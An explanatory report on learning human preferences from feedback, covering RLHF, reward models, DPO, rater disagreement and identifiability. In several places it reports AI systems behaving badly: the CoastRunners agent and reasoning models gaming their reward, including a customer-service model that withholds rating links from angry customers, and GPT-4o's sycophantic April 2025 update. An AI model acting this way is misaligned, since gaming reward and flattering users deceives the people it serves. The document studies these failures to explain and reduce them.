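# Learning human preferences from feedback, and why the feedback is ambiguous

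## The task of learning what people want

Preference learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system works out what people want from their behavior, such as which of two answers they pick, how they drive, or which emails they mark as spam. Developers use it when they cannot write the goal down in full. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) uses CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, to show what can happen when they write down a simpler goal instead.

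OpenAI wanted a program to finish the boat race in the game CoastRunners quickly and, if possible, ahead of the other boats. It trained the program, or agent, by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries actions, receives a number called the reward, and shifts towards the actions that earn more of it. OpenAI used the game's score as the reward, but CoastRunners gives points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for finishing the course. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to meet them as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way along the track, its score was on average 20% higher than that of human players.

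The training worked, but OpenAI had wrongly assumed that the number it chose to reward would reflect the informal goal of finishing. Two of the remedies it proposed rely on people. Recordings of human players would have steered the agent toward the finish, since nearly all players try to complete the course. A very small amount of human feedback on the agent's attempts might also have stopped the circling.

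Language models, the systems behind chatbots, exploit the same sort of gap. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight test settings in which a model can score well by doing something its users do not want. In one, a customer service model is told to send every customer a link for rating the conversation, but it can protect its rating by not sending the link to angry customers. Every frontier model tested, most of them from 2025, gamed the task at least some of the time in more than half of the settings. In four pairs of open models, the version with extra reinforcement learning gamed the tasks 32% to 170% more often than the version it was trained from. Some of the settings are artificial (in one, the model is told which wrong answer will earn the most points), so the rates are a poor guide to everyday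 use. Çağatan (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, rewrote a set of older safety tasks as text and found that models collected high visible reward while doing badly on a hidden goal. Further training on the visible reward widened the gap.

### Preferences, rewards and feedback

Some tasks lack a clear marker of success like the finish line in CoastRunners. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. A reward for either task would have to be a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear how to write one. The researchers let people supply the goal instead. Contractors with no special expertise read a one- or two-sentence task description, watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips, and picked the better clip in each pair. About an hour of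 these judgements was enough to train a simulated robot to do a backflip.

In this report, a *preference* is a person's ranking of one outcome or answer above another. *Feedback* is any human signal from which a system infers preferences. A *rater*, called an "annotator" in many papers, is a person who gives comparisons or ratings for training or testing. A *reward function* is a rule that gives each outcome or action a number, which the system is trained to make large. In the boat race, the reward function was the game score. A *reward model* is a model trained on human feedback to predict such a number, for tasks where nobody can write the rule by hand. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) means training a reward model on feedback and then training a system to score highly on it.

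Converting a person's preferences, which are rankings, into a numerical reward requires an assumption. In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a single numerical scale can represent a person's preferences if those preferences meet a few conditions. One condition is that a person who ranks A above B and B above C also ranks A above C. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* (2026), a lecture from a course on RLHF, Lambert argues that raters meet essentially none of the conditions, because their preferences drift during and after the work and depend on context and on how the question is framed. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) allows that a true reward function might not exist for matters of taste. A learned reward is therefore best understood as a summary, good or bad, of people's choices.

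People give feedback in several ways, and each has its everyday form in a chatbot, a car and a mail filter.

| Kind of feedback | Chatbot | Car | Mail filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison: a judgement that one of two answers or behaviours is better | A user picks the better of two answers shown side by side | A passenger tries two driving styles and picks one | A user says which of two messages belongs at the top |
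| Rating: a score for one answer or behaviour by itself | A user gives a thumbs-down | A passenger gives the ride four stars | A user marks a message as important |
| Demonstration: a record of a person doing the task | A rater writes out a good answer | A person drives the route | A user sorts a week's mail by hand |
| Intervention: a moment at which a person overrides a running system | A user stops an answer halfway | A driver presses the brake | A user pulls a message out of the spam folder |
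| Click | A user follows a link in the answer | A passenger taps one of the suggested routes | A user opens one newsletter and skips another |
| Report | A user flags an answer as dangerous | A passenger reports that the car stopped in a bad place | A user presses "Report spam" |

Companies use these signals. OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT as an extra reward signal when training an April 2025 update. Google (2007) told Gmail users that reporting spam adjusts their own filter and that, once enough other people have reported similar messages, the system blocks such mail for everyone. Metz and colleagues describe a common division between explicit feedback, which a person gives consciously, and implicit feedback, such as a facial expression. Most clicks are implicit, and so are many interventions, since a driver who brakes is usually trying to slow the car rather than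 teach it.

Comparisons have become the usual form of feedback for language models. Lambert illustrates the reason with two chatbots' poems about an optimistic goldfish. Neither poem is correct or incorrect, but a reader who could not have written either can still say which is better. Christiano and colleagues found that in some domains people gave comparisons more easily than numerical scores, and that the comparisons were just as useful for learning what they wanted.

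### From choices to numbers

Comparisons produce rankings, while reinforcement learning needs numbers. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each option a reward, r, and makes the chance of choosing A over B depend only on the difference between the two rewards:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here exp is the exponential function. If the rewards are equal, the difference is 0 and exp(0) is 1, so the chance is 1 / (1 + 1), or 50%. A difference of 1 gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), about 73%. A difference of 3 gives 1 / (1 + 0.05), about 95%. Christiano and colleagues point out that chess ratings use the same idea, since the gap in Elo points between two players gives an estimate of how likely one is to beat the other.

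In practice, developers have the recorded choices but not the rewards, so they use the formula to find the rewards that make those choices most probable. If people pick A over B 73 times in 100, the best-fitting rewards differ by about 1. The choices determine only this difference, so the absolute level is arbitrary. Rewards of 5 and 4 predict the same choices as rewards of 105 and 104.

The plain formula also implies that people almost never choose wrongly when one option is obviously better. Christiano and colleagues allowed for slips by assuming that a rater answers at random 10% of the time. With that assumption, the predicted agreement for a difference of 3 falls from 95% to about 91%, and it never exceeds 95%, however large the difference.

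The formula assumes that people make what researchers call Boltzmann-rational choices: they choose better options more often, but make mistakes, especially when the options are close. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, state the rule for any number of options: the chance of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β × r), where r is its reward and β measures how closely the person's choices follow the rewards. At β = 0 people pick at random, and when β is large they pick the best option nearly every time. With two options and β = 1, the rule is the Bradley–Terry formula. With two options and β = 3, a person picks the better one about 95% of the time if its reward is higher by 1. There is some evidence that mistakes are more likely when options are close. In the human experiments of *CLARIFY* (2025), people compared segments of behaviour more accurately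 when the gap between the segments' scores was wider. People's errors may still be systematic in other ways, and *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) points to methods that model systematic departures from the best choice.

The rule also applies to feedback that does not look like a choice. Jeon and colleagues treat switching a robot off as a choice between pressing the button, which keeps the robot where it is, and doing nothing, which lets it carry on with its plan. Someone who presses the button has ranked stopping above the plan. A driver's braking can be interpreted the same way. In a comparison, both options are known because the system showed them to the person, but learning from a demonstration or an intervention needs an assumption about what else the person could have done. If that assumption is wrong, the system can learn the wrong rewards.

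Inverse reinforcement learning starts with observed behaviour and infers a reward function on which that behaviour would score well, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the reward function and searches for the behaviour. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses driving as an example. Drivers trade off speed, following distance, lane changes and other factors, and would struggle to write down how much each one matters, but they can demonstrate the trade-offs by driving. The paper's method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, so only the weights have to be learned. The approach also works outside the laboratory. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) reports that learning route preferences from people's trips improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24% worldwide.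 *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) had already identified the main difficulty, that many reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal.

### Four sources of ambiguity

That difficulty is one of four that can leave it unclear what a person wants, even after they have given feedback. The four are easy to confuse because they can all lead to the same wrong guess, but they have different causes, and more data helps with some more than others.

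Several preferences can fit the same data. Suppose a user picks a short, friendly answer over a long, dry one. The user may like short answers, friendly ones, or both. Repeating the comparison would not distinguish these possibilities, but comparing a short, dry answer with a long, friendly one could help. Jeon and colleagues describe a similar case in which a robot offers two paths to the same goal, one across a rug and one around it. The robot can learn about the person's preferences regarding the rug from their choice, but not about the goal, because both paths end there.

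A model that learns from a person's feedback may not know the reasons behind it. When a Gmail user reports a newsletter as spam, the message might be a fraud, or the user might have signed up for it last year and lost interest. Google's *Report spam in Gmail* advises people who have lost interest to click "Unsubscribe", but not everyone reads help pages, and the report alone does not distinguish the two cases. The user's reason is an example of *hidden context*, the term researchers use for anything that affects a person's feedback but never reaches the model that learns from it.

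People can prefer different answers without any of them being mistaken. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the example of a detailed answer that one user prefers and another finds too verbose. But the usual form of the Bradley–Terry model gives each answer one reward for everybody, which assumes that all raters share the same underlying preference, as the statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes. If 73 out of 100 people always want the detailed answer and the other 27 never do, the model assigns the group a reward difference of about 1, the same as it would assign to a single person who chooses the detailed answer 73% of the time.

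The request itself may be *underspecified*, meaning that it has more than one reasonable reading. A user who types "make this shorter" under a two-page letter may want one page or one paragraph. Sometimes a listener can work out the meaning by considering what else the speaker could have said. A robot told "Do not go into the water" could obey by standing still, but Jeon and colleagues observe that a person who wanted it to stand still would have said so. This reasoning doesn't reveal how long the letter should be, so the system has to guess or ask.

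## How language models learn from comparisons and ratings

A chatbot starts out as a model that predicts the next word of ordinary text, which is a different task from answering requests well. Developers usually train it to answer requests in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers written by people or other models. In the second stage, RLHF, it learns from people's comparisons of its own answers. People can often judge an answer they could not have written, as with the goldfish poems, and the survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* adds that ideal written answers are slow and expensive to collect.

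### From comparisons to a reward model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned its GPT-3 model into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Most later work follows the same method. OpenAI collected about 33,000 prompts from its customers and raters, and had its models write several answers to each. A rater then ranked four to nine answers to the same prompt. Ranking is a quick way to gather comparisons, because ranking four answers gives six pairwise comparisons and ranking nine gives 36.

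The reward model learns from those pairs. It starts as a copy of the fine-tuned language model, but developers replace the last layer, which predicts words, with one that puts out a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and an answer y. Training then makes the following quantity as small as possible, averaged over all the pairs:

loss = −ln σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Here y_w is the answer the rater preferred, y_l is the other one, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). The σ term is therefore the Bradley–Terry probability of the rater's choice. The loss is small when the reward model assigns high probabilities to the choices in the data, so minimizing it is maximum likelihood estimation.

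Suppose raters compare answers A and B ten times and pick A eight times. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance of that exact sequence of choices is σ(d)⁸ × (1 − σ(d))², where d is A's reward minus B's. This chance is about 0.1% at d = 0, 0.59% at d = 1, and 0.51% at d = 2. It peaks at 0.67%, where σ(d) equals the observed share of 0.8, so the fitted difference is ln(0.8 / 0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39. If raters had picked A all ten times, there would be no peak, and the fit would keep improving as d grew.

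Real datasets rarely contain the same pair ten times. The reward model is one network that scores every answer, so it fits all the comparisons together and applies what it learns from one pair to similar answers. This makes it useful on new answers, but also gives it biases that its raters did not have. For example, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) found that a reward model for summaries had learned to favour length more than people did. In the study, people made small edits that improved a summary. When an edit also made the summary shorter, other people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

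### Raising the reward without drifting too far

In the last step, the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits the size of each update. The quantity that training raises, averaged over prompts and answers, is:

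r(x, y) − τ × ln(π(y given x) / π_ref(y given x))

π is the probability that the model in training assigns to an answer, and π_ref is the probability that the starting model assigns to it. The second part penalizes the model for differing from the starting model, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. With τ = 0.1, the penalty for an answer that has become 100 times as likely as it was at the start is 0.1 × ln 100, or about 0.46 points of reward.

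Without the penalty, the language model could learn to give answers that the reward model scores too highly. Stiennon and colleagues tested this by training several summarisers against an early reward model, each with a weaker penalty than the last, and asking people to judge the summaries. Light training improved the summaries. With heavier training, people's ratings fell but the predicted reward did not, and eventually people liked the summaries with higher predicted rewards less. The penalty keeps answers similar to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are most reliable. It also discourages the language model from settling on a single way of answering.

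Collecting new comparisons throughout training also helps. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their feedback at the start, the program playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. They fixed this by continuing to ask people about the program's current behaviour. Ouyang and colleagues describe a similar loop, in which raters compare answers from the newest model and the developers train a new reward model on those comparisons. They also added a third term to their objective, which rewards the model for still predicting ordinary text well, because plain RLHF had lowered its scores on some standard language tests.

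Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same goal without training a separate reward model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the derivation. For any reward function, the model that best balances reward against drift gives each answer its starting probability multiplied by exp(r / τ), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging this gives r(x, y) as τ × ln(π(y given x) / π_ref(y given x)), plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt. That term cancels when two answers are compared, so developers can put the language model's own probabilities into the Bradley–Terry loss and train on the comparisons directly. If τ = 1 and training has doubled the probability of answer A and halved that of B, the implied reward difference is ln 4, the same as in the example above. The original paper, *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023),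 reports that DPO with almost no tuning performed similarly to or better than PPO-based RLHF. It leaves open how far the over-training that Stiennon and colleagues saw also affects DPO. Using DPO instead of RLHF makes little difference to the ambiguity of the feedback, since both methods fit the same formula to the same choices.

### The raters behind the early systems

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on a set of simulated robot tasks using only 700 human comparisons between pairs of clips. Each comparison took contractors three to five seconds on average. The researchers used 5,500 comparisons for Atari games, where the results were more mixed. In Qbert, the program trained on human feedback did not get past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to judge.

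Language was harder to judge consistently. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), raters from Scale AI picked the best of four texts. They matched the researchers' choices 38% of the time when judging sentiment and 46% of the time when judging summaries, compared with the 25% expected by chance. The paper also warns that if the same raters train a model and then test it, a good result shows that the model has learned to satisfy those raters, and training rewards it for exploiting quirks in how they judge.

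Stiennon and colleagues responded by giving their raters detailed instructions, answering questions in a shared chat room and providing regular feedback on performance, over thousands of hours of rating. They collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. Raters now agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73%). People preferred the summaries of a model trained using these comparisons, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%.

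InstructGPT extended the method to almost any written request. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, chosen partly for how well they spotted harmful answers. The contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and members of a separate group, whose judgements were not used for training, agreed with each other 77.3% of the time. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and they preferred even a 1.3-billion-parameter version to the full 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

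Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the preferences were those of their raters, who had not written the prompts and could misread what a customer had wanted. The raters' instructions prioritised helpfulness during training but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final tests. A reward model trained on the choices of four-fifths of the raters predicted the choices of the remaining fifth 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the raters it had learned from. The small drop shows that the model had not just memorised a few people's tastes. However, all the raters came from one hiring process, and they disagreed with each other on more than one comparison in five.

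### What training recovers when the formula is wrong

The procedure assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, but they may not. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) proved that, with enough data, training finds the Bradley–Terry probabilities closest to the real ones, giving more weight to pairs that the dataset compares more often. The match is exact if the real choices follow the formula; otherwise, some error remains no matter how much data of the same kind is added.

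The rewards a model learns can depend on which answers the developer chooses to compare, as well as on what people prefer. Suppose people pick A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 80% of the time. No three rewards can reproduce these circular preferences. If the dataset contains all three pairs equally often, the closest fit gives A, B and C the same reward and predicts 50% for every pair, as if people were indifferent. If the dataset instead contains the pair C and A only a tenth as often as each of the other two, the best-fitting rewards fall by about 1 from A to B and by another 1 from B to C. The model then predicts that people will choose A over C 88% of the time, although the same people actually choose C 80% of the time.

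Pukdee and colleagues tested the result on artificial data designed to violate the formula. As the number of comparisons grew from 128 to about 131,000, the learned rewards moved steadily towards the predicted closest fit. The predicted probabilities were still off by 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 for data that followed the formula.

They also say the formula is safe if, for a given prompt, the winning and losing answers come from two independent sources, as when one model writes good answers and another writes bad ones. Developers can arrange this when they build a dataset from scratch. But if they produce the winning answer by editing the losing one, the two are not independent, so the formula may fit such data badly.

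Even with a correct formula, a reward model needs suitable comparisons to learn from. Pukdee and colleagues also trained the same simple reward model on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested all four versions on general instructions. The version trained on similar instructions ranked 82% of the test pairs correctly, while the two trained on datasets that emphasise safety ranked 74% and 75% correctly. The safety datasets contained large differences in reward but few comparisons of the kind that mattered in the test. Another reward model supplied the "correct" answers, so the test measures agreement with that model and only indirectly with people.

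### AI raters, rubrics and checkable answers

Human comparisons are now one signal among several. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists questions that OpenAI tries to cover with its reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. Developers also have to decide how much each signal counts, which shapes how the finished model behaves.

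For some tasks, a program can judge a model's answers by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution or running tests on code. Developers call training on these judgements reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) studies three language models whose developers publish a copy from each stage of training. All three went through supervised fine-tuning and then a form of direct preference optimisation. Two of them, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, then had a final stage of training on checkable answers.

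Most requests have no checkable answer, and for those, developers increasingly use another language model as the rater. They give it a rubric, a written list of what to reward, and train their model on the scores. Developers can read and correct a rubric, which gives it an advantage over a crowd of raters. But its wording can introduce unintended biases, such as sycophancy, which means telling users what pleases them instead of what is true or useful.

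In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) tested how training against a written rubric could make a model sycophantic. From about 3,600 values that AI models express in real conversations, they picked 20, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make an AI judge favour sycophantic answers. They then trained a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, against rubrics that either emphasised or suppressed those values. After 1,000 training steps, the models trained on the emphasised rubrics wrongly agreed with users 2.95 percentage points more often. The effect was modest even though the values were chosen to produce it, and values picked at random pushed in both directions. Still, the result shows that replacing human raters with a written rubric doesn't guarantee that a model will avoid sycophancy, even when every value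 in the rubric sounds harmless.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure of this kind came from real users' ratings. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The update combined an extra reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks with several other changes, including fresher data and changes to the model's memory of past chats. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

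Before launch, the combined model also generally scored well on OpenAI's standard test sets, and the small share of users who received it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers, who chat with each new model to get a feel for it, reported that its behaviour seemed slightly off. Their concerns were mostly about tone and style, and none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy. None of OpenAI's pre-launch tests measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI gave more weight to the test scores and A/B results than to the testers' impressions, and launched the model.

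OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday the company could see something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

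In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first attributed the failure to focusing too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It gave a more detailed account on 2 May. The company believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

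An added signal can do this even when the main one has no fault. Suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 2 points and a flattering one 1, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings give the candid answer 1 point and the flattering one 3. If the main signal carries 80% of the weight, the candid answer wins by 1.8 to 1.4. At equal weights, the flattering answer wins by 2 to 1.5.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and neither post reports a training run without the thumbs signal, so it is unknown how much that signal contributed. The A/B test's failure is easier to understand. OpenAI says such tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so the company was checking the model partly with the same kind of feedback it had just trained on. The 2019 paper had warned about this mistake with feedback from hired raters, whereas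 here the feedback came from ChatGPT's users.

OpenAI still described user ratings as often useful, because "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong." The user wrote the request and knows what it meant, while a hired rater has to guess. Clicks also come from the real mix of things people use a chatbot for, which a team of 40 contractors cannot easily reproduce. But a click does not show the user's reason, and a user may give a thumbs-down to a correct answer they did not want to hear. OpenAI kept collecting ratings after the rollback and said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. It also added tests for sycophancy to its launch process and committed to blocking a launch over behaviour problems, even when the A/B results look good.

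### Whether people rate sycophantic answers higher

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic examined whether human raters favor answers that match the user's views. They took 15,000 pairs of answers that raters had compared for helpfulness and had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive. They then fitted a statistical model to see which features predicted the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently one of the best predictors, though not always the best. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also rewarded truthfulness.

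Small biases can still matter once training amplifies them. Sharma and colleagues used the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 to pick the best of many candidate answers, then repeated this after adding a line to the conversation in which the user explicitly asked for the truth. The answers picked without that line were less truthful. The reward model could evidently distinguish truthful answers from untruthful ones fairly well, but its ordinary scores did not always rank the truthful ones first.

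Agreeing with someone is often the right thing to do, which weakens this evidence. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore checked whether the user's claim was valid before counting agreement as a fault. They applied an AI grader, which matched human judgements about 92% of the time, to three public datasets. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, paid raters play the part of the user. In Chatbot Arena, real users vote between two models. Community Alignment collects choices from people in five countries to study differing values.

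| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

People preferred agreeable answers only slightly, and often when the user was right. Such a preference is more worrying when the user is wrong, and in those cases the results varied between datasets. When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, the gap was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The two datasets differed in their people, prompts and instructions, so it is unclear which of these matters. The results suggest that a preference for flattery is not a fixed property of human feedback, and that developers can reduce it by changing how they collect comparisons.

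Existing comparisons cannot show how people respond when the problem is their own, so researchers have run experiments. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two, with 1,604 participants in total. In the first, 804 people imagined being the narrator of a quarrel in which most outside observers had judged the narrator to be wrong, then read an AI answer that either sided with the narrator or did not. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had made either sycophantic or not. In both experiments, people rated the sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. They were also more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Compared with people who received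 non-sycophantic answers, their willingness to repair it was 28% lower in the first experiment and 10% lower in the second. If those quality ratings were used as training data, they would reward answers that made people less willing to repair their relationships.

The same preference appears when people choose between assistants. In an experiment from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, then picked the one they most wanted to keep talking to. They chose the sycophantic one 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it had understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it had given the most useful advice. A thumbs-up from such a user would reflect how the conversation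 felt, but a reward model could easily treat it as a judgement of the advice.

But more flattery does not keep raising ratings. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. Three were told to put accuracy first, to be gently agreeable, or to be strongly agreeable, and a plain version got no extra instructions. On a test in which a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version ended up right 81.9% of the time, the plain version 59.6%, and the strongly agreeable version 8.7%. Two hundred people then each discussed policy questions with one of the versions. They rated their satisfaction with the accuracy-first version at 3.76 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.41 for the plain version, and found the accuracy-first version less respectful. But the two agreeable versions scored no higher than the plain one.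 In a second study, 198 people used the assistants for feedback on emails they had written, and the quality of the final emails did not differ measurably between versions.

*Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) found a similar limit with answers written at five levels of agreement, from critical to extremely sycophantic. People thought better of neutral or affirming answers than of critical or openly sycophantic ones. Together, the two studies suggest that people mark answers down for blunt disagreement more than they mark them up for extra flattery. Training on such ratings would make a critical model more agreeable, but only up to a point. However, Naveed and Fain could not separate disagreement from tone, so people may have rated the accuracy-first version lower because of its manner. If so, disagreeing more warmly might recover much of the lost approval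 without reducing accuracy.

People's ratings may not be the main source of sycophancy. Yang and colleagues measured it at each stage of training in their three open models, using three tests: whether a model drops a correct answer under pressure, whether it echoes the user's opinions, and whether it protects the user's self-image. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, before any training on preferences, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they would show after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by 4.2 points on average. OLMo 3's rate of echoing users' opinions rose more, from 81.8% to 93.5%, after its last stage of training, which used checkable answers and no human raters.

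That is strong evidence that preference data is not to blame for all sycophancy, so developers who clean up only their comparisons will leave much of the problem in place. The evidence is weaker for GPT-4o, because the three models are small (3 to 8 billion parameters) and their developers trained them on fixed sets of comparisons. OpenAI was adding a stream of clicks from its own users to the training of a model already in service, which changed the balance of its reward signals.

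## Why the same feedback fits many different preferences

Many of the failures described so far arose because people misjudge answers, enjoy flattery, or make choices that the Bradley–Terry formula does not allow. Even without these problems, a system may be unable to work out what a person wants. This can happen even when one person gives all the feedback, so the data hides no disagreement between people, and the system has unlimited data and an exact model of how that person turns preferences into choices. Researchers call a reward function *partially identifiable* when even unlimited data of a given kind narrows it only to a set of candidates.

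In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell identified the simplest case. A system watches an expert who always acts optimally and looks for a reward function that makes the expert's behaviour optimal. A reward of zero for everything works, because it makes every behaviour optimal, including the expert's. Another useless solution gives a reward of 1 for whatever the expert does in each situation and 0 for anything else. It reproduces the expert's habits but carries no information about their purpose. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function that makes the expert's behaviour beat the alternatives by the widest margin. This excludes the zero reward, but it is a rule of thumb, and nothing in the expert's behaviour shows that the function it picks is the right one.

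Assuming that the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational also rules out the zero reward, because such a person would act at random if every reward were zero. Their occasional mistakes show how close the options are in value. But Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that, for a closely related model of noisy choice, some ambiguity remains even if the observer knows exactly how often the expert takes each action. For example, a task with 10 situations and 4 possible actions in each has 40 unknown rewards. The observer learns four probabilities per situation, but only three are independent because the four must add up to 1. That gives 30 facts for 40 unknowns, so one number per situation remains undetermined.

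The free numbers describe how good it is to be in each situation. A person may choose an action for its immediate reward or for the situation it leads to, and we can't tell which from their behaviour in one environment. Algorithms therefore rely on assumptions to set the free numbers. Cao and colleagues point out that many popular methods in effect treat the demonstrator as short-sighted.

### What demonstrations and comparisons leave open

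In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out how much ambiguity each kind of feedback leaves. They put two reward functions in the same group if a person with either one would always give the same feedback. Unlimited data can then identify the right group, but not which function in the group is the person's.

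For each use of a reward function, some differences between reward functions don't matter. If a system only has to act well, any reward function that makes the same actions best will do. Write f(R) for the feedback that reward function R produces and g(R) for the result the developer needs, such as the best behaviour. The feedback is sufficient if f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies g(R₁) = g(R₂). In the rug example from Jeon and colleagues, the user's choice of path is enough for planning other routes to the same goal, but not for choosing a new goal.

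Skalse and colleagues proved that even unlimited demonstrations by a Boltzmann-rational person leave the reward function ambiguous in two main ways. Reward can be moved between the steps of a path, or between the possible outcomes of an action, and still fit the same demonstrations.

One way of moving reward between steps is called *potential shaping*. Suppose a path runs from A to B to C, and the discount is 0.9, so each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9. One reward function gives 0 for the step to B and 1 for the step to C, for a total of 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Another gives 4.5 for the step to B and −4 for the step to C, for a total of 4.5 − 0.9 × 4 = 0.9. The two functions lead to the same behaviour, even though, read literally, the first describes someone who wants to reach C and the second describes someone who loves arriving at B and hates going on.

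The general recipe gives every state a number, called its potential, and adds to each step 0.9 times the potential of the state it enters, minus the potential of the state it leaves. In the example, B has a potential of 5 and the other states have 0. This adds 4.5 to the step into B and subtracts 5 from the step out. The step out comes one step later, so the 5 counts as 4.5 and cancels the gain. For a person who starts at B, every way of leaving is worth 5 less, so the ranking of those ways stays the same. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) that potential shaping never changes which behaviour is best. They also proved that no other added reward is guaranteed to preserve the best behaviour without further assumptions about the environment.

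A demonstrator chooses an action before knowing how it will turn out, so only the action's average reward affects the choice. Reward can therefore be shifted between the possible outcomes without changing the demonstrator's behavior, as long as the average stays the same. If two outcomes are equally likely, for example, rewards of 1 and 1 have the same average as rewards of 2 and 0, and no number of demonstrations in that environment will distinguish the two pairs.

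Comparisons of whole behaviours can distinguish raters with different rewards, because the rater sees how each behaviour turned out. A rater who assigns rewards of 1 and 1 to two outcomes would pick either equally often, while a rater who assigns 2 and 0 would usually pick the first. Comparisons of short fragments narrow down the rewards further. If a person with β = 1 prefers a single step to doing nothing 73% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula puts the reward for that step at about 1, so a reward altered by potential shaping would no longer fit the person's choices.

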